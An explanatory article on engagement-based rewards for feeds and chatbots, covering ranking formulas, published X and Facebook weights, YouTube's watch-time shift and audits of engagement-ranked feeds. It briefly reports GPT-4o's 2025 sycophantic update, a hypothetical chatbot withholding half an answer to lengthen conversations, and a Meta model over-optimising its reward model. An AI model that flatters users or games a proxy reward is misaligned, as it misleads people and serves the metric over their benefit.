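# Engagement, time spent and turn count as reward signals for chatbots and content feeds

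## What an engagement reward is and what it stands in for

A content feed picks the next post or video a person sees, a chatbot composes the next reply, and the companies that run them need some way to score those choices. An engagement reward is a score based on users' behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, minutes spent, messages exchanged and visits on later days. Engineers use it to train a system, to order the items on a screen, or to decide which of two versions to release. It is a proxy reward, meaning a measurable quantity that a company tries to increase in place of the outcome it wants, which here is roughly that the product benefits its users. Engagement and benefit often go together, but the company can observe only engagement.

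### What the log holds

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, had over 300 million daily users at the time of *KuaiRand* (2022), which introduced a public dataset of the app's logs and reported that users averaged about 128 minutes a day. In the full-screen view, each video starts by itself, so there is no click to record, and much of the information comes from view time. The rest comes from buttons for liking the video, visiting the author's profile and following the author. According to *UniRank* (2026), a benchmark for ranking models, the released data for every video shown include the time to the millisecond, the tab the user was in, the play time and six labels for what the user did.

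Suppose this person meant to be asleep by 11 p.m. but finishes forty videos, skips sixty, likes three and closes the app at 12:40 a.m. The log gains a hundred rows, none of which records when they meant to be asleep. Kuaishou has "Do not recommend" and "Report" buttons, but *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), an analysis of the same dataset, found that only about 29% of users gave such negative feedback on at least one video during the month of data collection.

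The next day the same person opens a chatbot character on Instagram to talk about a quarrel with their sister. A message and its reply make a turn, and an unbroken series of turns makes a session. In *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes how Meta built its social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) list the signals they tried to predict: whether the user writes again within ten minutes, reacts with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or leaves written feedback. Chai Research has an app that hosts chatbots that play friends and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) report that Chai logs when users press the button to regenerate a reply, along with star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of responses. Both companies can also see whether the user comes back, but not whether the user and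 their sister made up.

### The reward written out

*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) treats dialogue as a decision process, and a feed can be described the same way. At each step, the system observes a state (the conversation so far, or the user's profile and recent viewing), takes an action (a reply, or a video), receives a reward, and moves to a new state. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy, usually written π. A step is one turn in a chat or one item shown in a feed.

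A generic engagement reward for step *t* looks like this:

$$r_t = w_e e_t + w_\tau \tau_t + w_n n_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the engagement term, the number of logged actions at that step (clicks, likes, replies, shares) or a model's prediction of that number. The time term $\tau_t$ is the minutes the user spends on the step. The turn term $n_t$ counts exchanges between user and chatbot, so it is 1 for each completed turn and 0 throughout an ordinary feed. Designers choose the weights $w_e$, $w_\tau$ and $w_n$, which set how much each term contributes to the reward. If $w_e = 2$ and $w_\tau = 1$, a video that the user watches for thirty seconds and likes gets a reward of 2.5, the same as two and a half minutes of watching with no logged action.

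A weight can be zero or negative. Gao and colleagues list turns per session as something to minimise for bots that answer questions or book restaurants, and to maximise for bots that chat. The sign depends on what the designers think the user came for. Real formulas are also much longer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop of platform staff and academics, describes the core of a typical feed as a weighted sum of predicted actions, with hundreds of further terms and adjustments on top.

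One step is rarely the whole concern, so the objective adds the steps up:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With γ = 0.9, if a user stays for three steps worth 1 each and then leaves, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over all the ways users might respond when the system follows policy π. J is therefore the expected discounted sum of rewards. It rises when the reward per step is larger, and when users stay for more steps or come back.

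### Four uses of one signal

Almost no company has this formula in its code. Companies instead have a signal, such as "the user came back", and they use it in quite different ways.

An engagement signal can serve as a label for a predictive model. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) labeled each response in logs from an AI assistant run by Meta. The label was 1 if the user started a new session within six hours of the old one ending, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the response. Training such a classifier does not change what users see. The classifier is called a reward model when someone uses it to score outputs.

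An engagement reward can serve as a ranking score. For each candidate post, a feed predicts the probability of each user action, multiplies it by that action's weight, and adds the results. It then sorts the posts by their totals. Chatbots can rank replies in the same way. At Chai, the language model generated several responses, the reward model scored them, and the user received the top one, with no change to the language model itself.

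The term "reward" applies literally in reinforcement learning, where the training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. Nie and colleagues on Meta's character team used reinforcement learning, but their main reward came from a model that predicted which reply trained annotators would find more engaging. They judged the models of user signals too easy to exploit as rewards, and used them only to help choose training examples. They also optimised a single reply to a fixed conversation history, so the calculation included no sum over future turns.

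Finally, developers can use the signal to judge the results of an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour. Meta's character team typically gave each version 10% of traffic and compared the versions over a week on two metrics. "Breadth" is the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged, and "depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once.

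Judging by published accounts, most deployed systems use engagement as a label, a ranking score and an evaluation metric, and few train on its long-run sum. So the claim that a chatbot "maximises the discounted sum of engagement" may be a literal description of an algorithm or a loose description of a company. The loose description can still be fair, because a company that keeps whichever version scores higher on engagement will, over years, move its product towards engagement, whether or not it ever trains a model on it directly. Nie and colleagues present their whole process as climbing a landscape whose height is engagement. They built fifteen versions, and seven of the eight released after the public launch raised both breadth and depth of engagement, by as much as 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

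In this looser case, the length of the test sets the horizon. A change that wears users out on day eight looks fine in a seven-day test. Some platforms partly correct for this. Cunningham and colleagues describe launch tests of one or two weeks alongside six- to twelve-month comparisons with users who never received the new features.

### Engagement and approval

Engagement means the user acts, stays or comes back, while approval means the user gives a thumbs-up or picks one answer over another. A person can argue with a chatbot for an hour in rising irritation, engaging a lot without approving, or can thank it for a one-line answer and close the tab, approving with little engagement. In a 2018 passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg said that the closer a Facebook post comes to the limit of what the rules allow, the more engagement it tends to draw, including from people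 who later tell the company they disliked it.

The two do overlap. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up both correlated highly with their model of annotators' preferences. But approval has faults of its own. The best-known failure of a chatbot reward involved an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (agreement or praise that pleases the user but that the facts do not support). The A/B tests had looked good. OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" among the metrics in such tests but names no training reward for minutes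 or turns, so the episode is poor evidence about such rewards.

A company can track one part of engagement without optimising for another. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that it pays attention instead to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It repeated in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it does not optimise for time spent. In the notation above, the weight on time is zero, and return visits are kept as a measure of success. Return visits are probably the better signal of the two for an assistant, but they are still ambiguous, because someone may come back within six hours either because the first answer was excellent or because it was wrong and the task needs doing again.

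### The thing the reward stands in for

"Well-being" covers several things that a study could measure. Momentary mood is how a person feels right now. Life satisfaction is how they rate their life as a whole. Functioning means sleep, work, relationships and progress towards goals. Considered preference is what they would endorse after thinking it over. For example, a Kuaishou user might wish the next morning that they had stopped watching at eleven.

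Measures of well-being often conflict. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer a mode built for long-term well-being. They give the examples of an athlete who takes pride in painful training and a person who enjoys scrolling with a bag of snacks while knowing that it does them no good. They emphasize functioning and life outcomes over the longer run. They also note that people habituate, so an improvement in mood today may be gone in a month. A claim that an app helps or harms well-being therefore means little without a stated measure.

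No company logs any of these at scale. An app records swipes automatically, but to measure life satisfaction a company has to ask users, preferably weeks later, and many won't answer. Companies that run feeds do survey users, but only about a small fraction of what the feeds show. When a user does report a bad outcome, the report comes after thousands of videos or hundreds of replies, with no indication of which ones mattered. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, and argue that training then relies on whatever signal is dense and available. Cunningham and colleagues add that changes to ranking seldom move measures of well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. It is plausible either that the effects are small or that the experiments are too short and the questionnaires too insensitive.

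### Why firms choose engagement, and the case that they are right to

Engagement has none of these problems. Chai assembled 50 million partial conversations and took the labels from users' own behaviour. Irvine and colleagues point out that the alternative was to pay contractors to rank tens of thousands of responses for each system. Speed matters as much as price. Chai could compare average conversation length after about twelve hours, whereas measuring the share of users still active on day thirty takes thirty days and requires keeping every user on the same chatbot throughout.

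Engagement also stands in for revenue. More time on a feed means more places to put advertisements, and Anderson and colleagues observe that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less. Subscriptions create a somewhat different incentive, since a subscriber who gets what they need in two minutes pays the same and costs less to serve.

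Convenience isn't the only argument, though. People's time is scarce and they have other things to do with it, so what they choose to spend it on is evidence about what they value, and arguably better evidence than a company's theory of what is good for them. There is some data behind this. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over the following three months, according to the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected. That result is close to circular, because a feed ranked to hold attention ought to hold attention. But several platforms also reported that users on chronological feeds were less likely to keep coming back, with the effect lasting months or years, and this is harder to dismiss. A person decides whether to open the app again while they are away from it. (The comparison flatters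 engagement a little, because the normal feeds in these experiments also included many terms for quality and other things.)

In a similar result for chatbots, Chai's reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. People open the app to be entertained, so these increases are probably not bad for them.

The argument works best when a person can judge the value on the spot, as with a joke or a song. It is weaker when the benefit or cost comes later, or when the user would rather stop but doesn't. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) formalizes the worry that engagement can be high because the content keeps the user hooked, or because the user takes longer than necessary to get what they came for.

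### When the measure becomes the target

All the evidence that engagement tracks value comes from existing systems, but optimising for engagement produces a different system, where the correlation may not hold. Suppose that longer conversations in last year's logs were better on average because good replies prompted follow-up questions. A chatbot trained to lengthen conversations may learn to write good replies, but it may also learn to withhold half the answer until the second message, a tactic too rare in last year's logs to have much effect on the correlation.

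This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that as training pushes up the proxy in language models, the true objective usually improves at first and then gets worse. The early improvement is why engagement rewards work at all and why the turning point is easy to miss.

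When Meta's character team tested the twelfth version of its model on prompts from real users, its reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for versions that had gone well. But in the A/B test, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The replies also used many more emojis. The team has since treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

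Li and colleagues found a related weakness even though nothing had been optimised against the score. Their first batch of new experiments included 22 comparisons between assistants of different capability tiers, and the classifier trained on six-hour returns got the direction of the engagement change wrong in all 22. A correction based mainly on the capability tiers fixed the direction. The classifier had learned from the logs of existing assistants, and its scores were misleading when the assistant changed.

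In both cases the proxy that failed was a model's *prediction* of engagement, and the engineers found out because they could check it against actual engagement in an A/B test. There is no such check on whether engagement reflects well-being. A new version that raised engagement but lowered well-being would still pass the same test.

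## The engagement term: predicted clicks, likes and replies

A feed has to choose posts before the user reacts to them, so it uses predicted engagement, usually a weighted sum of predicted actions. The company chooses the weights. Twitter (now X) has published its weights, and leaked documents describe how Facebook chose its own.

### From candidate posts to a sorted list

When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, the software first gathers candidate posts. In 2023 it gathered up to about 1,500, some from accounts the user followed and some from strangers, according to Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical explainer on X's role in the 2024 British riots. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which traces the code X released in August 2026, puts the number at a few thousand, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts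 by blocked authors.

For each remaining candidate, a model estimates the probability that this user will take each action. Twitter's 2023 model was a neural network with about 48 million parameters that used thousands of features of the user, the post and the user's past interactions. The current model is a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, and uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares. The documentation X (2026) released in May lists fifteen predicted actions, including liking a post, enlarging a photo and muting the author. The August code makes about sixty predictions. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates.

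The weighted sum is then:

$$S(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)$$

Here *u* is the user, *i* is the post, *a* is an action such as a reply, and $w_a$ is the weight on that action. S refines the engagement term $e_t$ by giving each kind of action its own weight. If the probabilities are accurate, sorting by S ranks posts by the average number of points each would earn from this user. The score covers only a single step (γ = 0 in the discounted sum), so it doesn't reward a post for bringing the user back tomorrow or penalize it for driving them away, unless the company tunes the weights with those outcomes in mind.

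X's August 2026 code adjusts the summed score in a few ways. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.

TikTok's ranker seems to have used similar predictions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites reports from December 2021 that described the ranker as predicting likes, comments and viewing time. Predicted viewing time makes its score a mix of an engagement term and a time term.

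### What a weight does

Twitter released its ranking code on March 31, 2023, and separately published the weights its ranking formula gave to predicted engagement. A predicted like had a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply 13.5. No major social media platform had disclosed such a formula before, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

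Suppose post A is a photo of a friend's new kitchen. The user has a 0.10 chance of liking it and a 0.002 chance of replying. Post B is a stranger's claim that people who buy kitchens like that are ruining the neighbourhood, and both chances are 0.02. Leaving out the other actions, the scores are:

$$S_A = 0.5 \times 0.10 + 13.5 \times 0.002 = 0.077$$

$$S_B = 0.5 \times 0.02 + 13.5 \times 0.02 = 0.28$$

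Post B ranks first, although the user is five times less likely to like it. With these probabilities, B ranks first whenever a reply has more than about 4.4 times the weight of a like. In 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight.

Whether that result is bad depends on what people write in their replies, since a thank-you and an insult are both logged as a reply. If post B were a friend asking how to move a sink, the probabilities could be identical and the ranking would probably serve the user well.

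X's August 2026 code weights a report at −234 and a like at 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the formula uses only one viewer's predicted behaviour, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received, so the weights don't support the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights also compensate for how rare some actions are. If a typical post has a 2% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, a reply needs 20 times the weight to contribute equally, so a ratio of 27 is weak evidence that Twitter valued replies far more than likes.

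With accurate predictions, though, the 2023 ranker would favor one more expected reply from a user over 26 more expected likes.

### How Facebook chose its weights

The model learns the probabilities from logs, but people choose the weights. From 2017, in its first well-documented choice of weights, Facebook counted each of its newer emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, an October 2021 Washington Post report based on internal documents. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step beyond tapping "like", so the post had probably made a stronger impression (Nieman Lab, 2021).

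In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced a larger change, built around what the company called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, give the points by which Facebook measured its success:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---:|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

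Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. KVIA, a US television station, reported from a company document that Facebook had surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. People said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction, and Facebook used the answers, alongside internal experiments, to adjust the weights.

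Zuckerberg presented the change as giving up time spent on Facebook to improve users' well-being, citing research that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting with others. Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as predicted, while comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, people found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

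Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying." It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while videos and articles on self-care struggled to reach people. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Publishers and parties have an interest in blaming Facebook, but its own data scientists reached a similar conclusion and traced much of the problem to the heavy weight the algorithm gave reshared material.

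The formula for S leaves out the problem shown by the Polish case. The ranker only scores the posts it is given, but the people who write posts can see what spreads. Once they adapt, even a feed in date order will contain more of whatever the weights favour.

The angry emoji's role in this is less clear than the headlines suggested. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the fivefold weight applied to all the new reactions, and the Cato Institute noted that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Most of the extra points therefore went to posts that people loved. However, a 2019 report on the effects of the new ranking, described by Nieman Lab, found that the angry reaction dominated many pages and that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, a staff member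 had warned early on that the weighting might favour controversial posts over agreeable ones.

By October 2021 Facebook had cut the weight on the "angry" reaction to zero, but this removed only the bonus for the emoji itself. Under the 2018 point values, a significant comment written in anger would still have added 30 points.

Facebook also tried changing a weight directly, which is better evidence than complaints. One component of the score, "downstream MSI", raised a post if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to an internal memo he would not launch the change if it materially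 reduced "meaningful social interactions", the same proxy the change was meant to repair.

### Twitter's weights in 2023 and X's in 2026

X released new ranking code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and Elon Musk promised updates every four weeks. The May documentation gives the formula without the weights, which X added in August, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

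The 2023 figures below come from Amnesty International's copy of Twitter's list. The 2026 figures are rounded and come from an analysis by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider that Social Media Today summarised. A dash means the action has no direct counterpart in the other list.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
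| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Visit the author's profile, then like or reply | 12 | – |
| Open the conversation, then like or reply | 11 | – |
| Stay in the conversation for over two minutes | 10 | – |
| Watch more than half of a video | 0.005 | – |
| Copy the link to the post | – | 20 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| "Show less", mute or block, as one action | −74 | – |
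| "Not interested" | – | −43 |
| Mute | – | −59 |
| Block | – | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023 nearly all the large positive weights were on conversation, with the largest on an exchange between a user and an author. By August 2026 copying a link had four times the weight of an ordinary reply. With the newer weights, the kitchen photo scores 0.06 and the complaint 0.11, so the complaint still ranks first, but by less. The code also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. The aim seems sensible, since a reply between friends is more likely to be part of a conversation both want.

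Published weights go out of date quickly. Narayanan explains that Twitter stored them apart from the code because engineers changed them often, and the 2023 list had already changed once by the time he wrote about it. Mick's commentary on the December 2026 code, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, lists the penalty for "not interested" as −43.2 in August, then −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes were increases of exactly 10% and the last was about 5%, which looks like engineers adjusting the weight in small steps and checking the results.

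The penalty became slightly weaker relative to likes, though. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order of the weighted sums unchanged. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, and a predicted "not interested" went from outweighing about 86 predicted likes to outweighing about 79.

### An audit of the whole ranker

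What ends up in people's feeds depends on the predictions and on what people post, as well as on the weights. Milli and colleagues studied the resulting feeds directly in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its formula. They recruited 806 American users through an online panel. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings of the two feeds.

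The researchers report each difference as a number of standard deviations, based on how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---:|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
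| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Anger stood out most among political tweets, where the difference in the anger authors expressed was 0.75. Readers of the engagement feed reported feeling more of every emotion the survey covered. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for retention and that pleasant feeds bring people back.

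The last two rows matter most for judging whether engagement stands in for value. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred what the ranker chose, so predicted engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But for political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the engagement feed increased time on the platform, and a company looking only at that result would have considered the feed a clear success.

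Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. Participants had said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown, and the researchers scored the answers 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of roughly twenty. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It also contained less partisan hostility, but almost all of that reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, so ranking by stated preference may well create an echo chamber.

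In a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group, hostile content fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise.

The simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, around half of them picked by engagement ranking. A platform could choose from thousands, including civil posts from political opponents, which were scarce in this pool. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, and people don't read as they normally would when they rate twenty tweets in a row. Labels from GPT-4, a language model, broadly agreed with participants' ratings of what the tweets expressed, so the findings are less likely to depend on how individual readers interpreted the tweets.

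The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. Twitter's ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what those accounts posted, so the comparison may understate the ranking's effect. The large weight on replies is a plausible explanation for the angry tweets, but the audit tested the ranker as a whole and cannot separate the effect of that weight from the effects of the other weights or the choice of candidate tweets.

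*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the "Following" and "For You" feeds of 715 X users who had each completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values. The algorithm was more likely to boost a post into "For You" if it conflicted with the user's values than if it matched them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to people engaging more with posts they disagreed with. The researchers have built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values its user states, but Epstein warns that this could also end up echoing the user's tastes.

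Evidence of lasting effects on attitudes is weaker. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after each tweet. They cite a 2023 experiment in which Guess and colleagues changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months. It found no significant effect on hostility between political camps. The experiment could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and people adjusted their posts in response, but it does suggest that seeing a few angrier tweets in a session does not necessarily make someone more hostile.

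### What penalties for hides and reports can repair

Negative weights are the usual remedy within the formula. In the kitchen example, the complaint leads by 0.203 points under the 2023 weights. A penalty of 74 cancels that lead if the user is only about 0.27 percentage points (roughly 1 in 365) more likely to press "show less", mute or block in response to the complaint than to the photo. Narayanan welcomed the large penalty because it lets people improve their feeds by taking a little time to mark what they don't want.

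The penalty works only if people press the negative-feedback button often enough for the model to learn when they will. On Kuaishou, about seven in ten users gave no negative feedback in a month. Most people who would rather not see a post scroll past it or reply to say so, and replying raises the predicted chance that they will reply next time. If weights like the published ones were already in use during the audit by Milli and colleagues, a penalty of 74 did not stop the ranker from favouring political tweets that people said they valued less.

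The penalty is also specific to the viewer. After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, false claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread on X and other platforms, and riots followed. Amnesty International argues that the penalty for reports comes too late in such cases, because it depends on users reporting a post that has already spread. This is not quite how the formula works, since the model predicts reports and can lower a post before anyone has reported it. But a person inclined to believe the rumour is unlikely to report it, so for that person the predicted penalty is close to zero and the post keeps its score. The people harmed by it may never have seen it. Amnesty International found no term in the score for whether a post was true or dangerous, only separate filters for content that broke the rules. (It was reading code from 2023 to explain events in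 2024, and X may have changed the ranker in between.)

X has begun to try a different fix, withholding points from posts it suspects of soliciting engagement. According to Mick, the December 2026 code checks for labels on posts that push people to reply, share or click, and X says that predicted replies do not count for posts with the reply label. Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on. The same release contains a 70% cut for strangers' posts that attract more than seven reposts per hundred likes, a pattern named "negativity" in X's code, but this cut is switched off. Both measures make the same action count more on some posts than on others, which a single weight per action cannot do.

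None of these penalties helps when someone enjoys a feed too much. The Kuaishou user who meant to be asleep by eleven may have liked all forty videos they finished, and so had no reason to hide any.

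## The time term: watch time, dwell time and session length

Watch time is the minutes of video a user plays. Dwell time is how long a post or article stays on the screen before the user moves on. Session length is the time from opening the app to leaving it. Any of these can serve as the time term τ. Their advantage over likes and replies is that every item a user sees gets a value, even if the user presses nothing. YouTube made watch time its leading signal in 2012, after several years of ranking by clicks.

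### Why YouTube stopped ranking by clicks

Cristos Goodrow, an engineer, took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team cared most about views. According to Business Insider, the engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. But users often switched to another video instead of finishing a long one, partly because the recommendations suited them badly.

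People click on a thumbnail and title before seeing the video, so a creator could get recommended by using a misleading picture, such as YouTube's own example of "cleavage thumbnails". With a reward for clicks, a viewer who leaves after five seconds counts as much as one who stays for an hour, and counts more if they then click on something else.

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) announced that time watched would count for more than clicks in ranking videos. It compared the old ranking to recommending a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. YouTube extended the change to search that October and reported that, after both changes, viewers clicked less and watched more.

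This fixed the problem with thumbnails, because a video with a misleading one now gets credit only for the few seconds before the viewer notices. It is harder to tell whether viewers were happier, since rewarding minutes instead of clicks should produce fewer clicks and more minutes either way. YouTube took the longer viewing as a sign that they were, and noted that it also brought in more revenue for creators.

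YouTube also credited a video for what the viewer watched afterwards. It told creators that it was "actually optimizing for how a video contributes to a longer viewing session". Some creators had started making shorter videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others had made longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that changing the length might not work. Viewers abandon a comedy sketch that drags on, for example, so making it longer might not add minutes.

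I doubt the warning was strong enough in the case of padding. Suppose everyone who starts a five-minute video finishes it. The creator then stretches it to eight minutes, and a fifth of viewers leave after two minutes while the rest finish. Average watch time still rises from 5 minutes to 6.8.

### Predicting minutes with a click model

To rank by watch time, a system must estimate the expected minutes per impression for each video before the user chooses one. An impression is one showing of the thumbnail, and an ignored thumbnail counts as zero minutes. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube estimated this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. In training, each clicked impression is weighted by the minutes watched, and each unclicked impression gets a weight of 1.

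*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* works through the reasons this succeeds. The simplest case is a set of *N* impressions that look identical to the model, so that it must give them all the same probability *p*. Users clicked on *k* of them and watched for *T* minutes in total. Training picks the *p* that minimises the weighted loss:

$$L(p)=-\left[T\ln p+(N-k)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

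Setting the derivative to zero gives $T/p=(N-k)/(1-p)$, and therefore:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{T}{N-k}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that the model learns. Now write $P=k/N$ for the click rate and $E=T/N$ for the expected minutes per impression. Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by *N* gives:

$$\frac{T}{N-k}=\frac{E}{1-P}\approx E(1+P)$$

If people click on only a small share of what they see, *P* is close to zero and the odds are close to *E*. Logistic regression computes the logarithm of the odds, *x*, so at serving time YouTube uses $e^x$ as the predicted watch time.

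For example, suppose 1,000 impressions lead to 40 clicks and 200 minutes of viewing. The learned odds are 200/960 = 0.208, which is 4% above the true figure of 200/1,000 = 0.2 minutes per impression, a difference that hardly matters.

But the error grows with the click rate. Suppose a second video also produces 200 minutes from 1,000 impressions, but from 200 clicks of one minute each. Its odds are 200/800 = 0.25, so it ranks above the first video although both get the same watch time per impression. The approximation therefore slightly favours clickbait, which watch time was supposed to remove. Engineers can fix this by also entering each clicked impression as an unclicked one with a weight of 1, which makes the denominator *N* and the odds exactly 0.2.

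In an autoplaying feed like Kuaishou's, counting each start as a click leaves no unclicked impressions, so the denominator is zero and this form of the method fails.

### What a minute can hide

Even a perfect prediction of time spent doesn't show what the user was doing during that time. A video keeps playing after the viewer has fallen asleep, and with autoplay on, this may be the longest session recorded that week.

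Time also adds up when a product is slow or confusing. Goodrow has testified that YouTube would regard endless scrolling as a failure, because having to scroll frustrates people. If someone spends ten minutes looking for a film and ninety minutes watching it, session length includes all hundred minutes. Watch time leaves out the search, since nothing is playing.

Watch time includes the time a viewer spends waiting for something to happen in a video. Todd Beaupré of YouTube, quoted by PPC Land, described a viewer who stays for a payoff that never comes, and said the company does not want to assume that "all time is valuable". YouTube uses surveys to distinguish time spent from satisfaction.

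Quick answers do worst under a time term. Suppose someone wants to know how to reset a router. One video shows them in 40 seconds, and another takes 12 minutes and shows the button near the end. If the person watches until they find the button, the second video can get up to 18 times as much reward for the same help. Time spent is a better guide to value when people want to pass the time, but even then the hundredth minute of an evening is probably worth less to them than the tenth, and a plain time term rewards both equally.

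Dwell time on text is even more ambiguous. A reader may stay on a post because it is absorbing, because it is badly written, or because they have put the phone down. A threshold limits how much long stays can distort the signal. One term in Twitter's 2023 formula rewarded a predicted stay of more than two minutes in a conversation, but gave no extra reward for a twenty-minute stay.

### Correcting for the length of a video

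Engineers have put most of their effort into a narrower problem, duration bias. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) defines it as the tendency of a model trained on raw watch time to over-favour long videos because they can be watched for longer. Suppose a user gives up on a ten-minute video after two minutes, then watches all of a 45-second one. Raw watch time scores the abandoned video at 120 seconds and the finished one at 45.

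The easiest correction is to divide watch time by video length, which gives 20% and 100%. This overcorrects, because viewers need almost no interest to finish a six-second clip, and a feed ranked by completion would fill up with very short videos.

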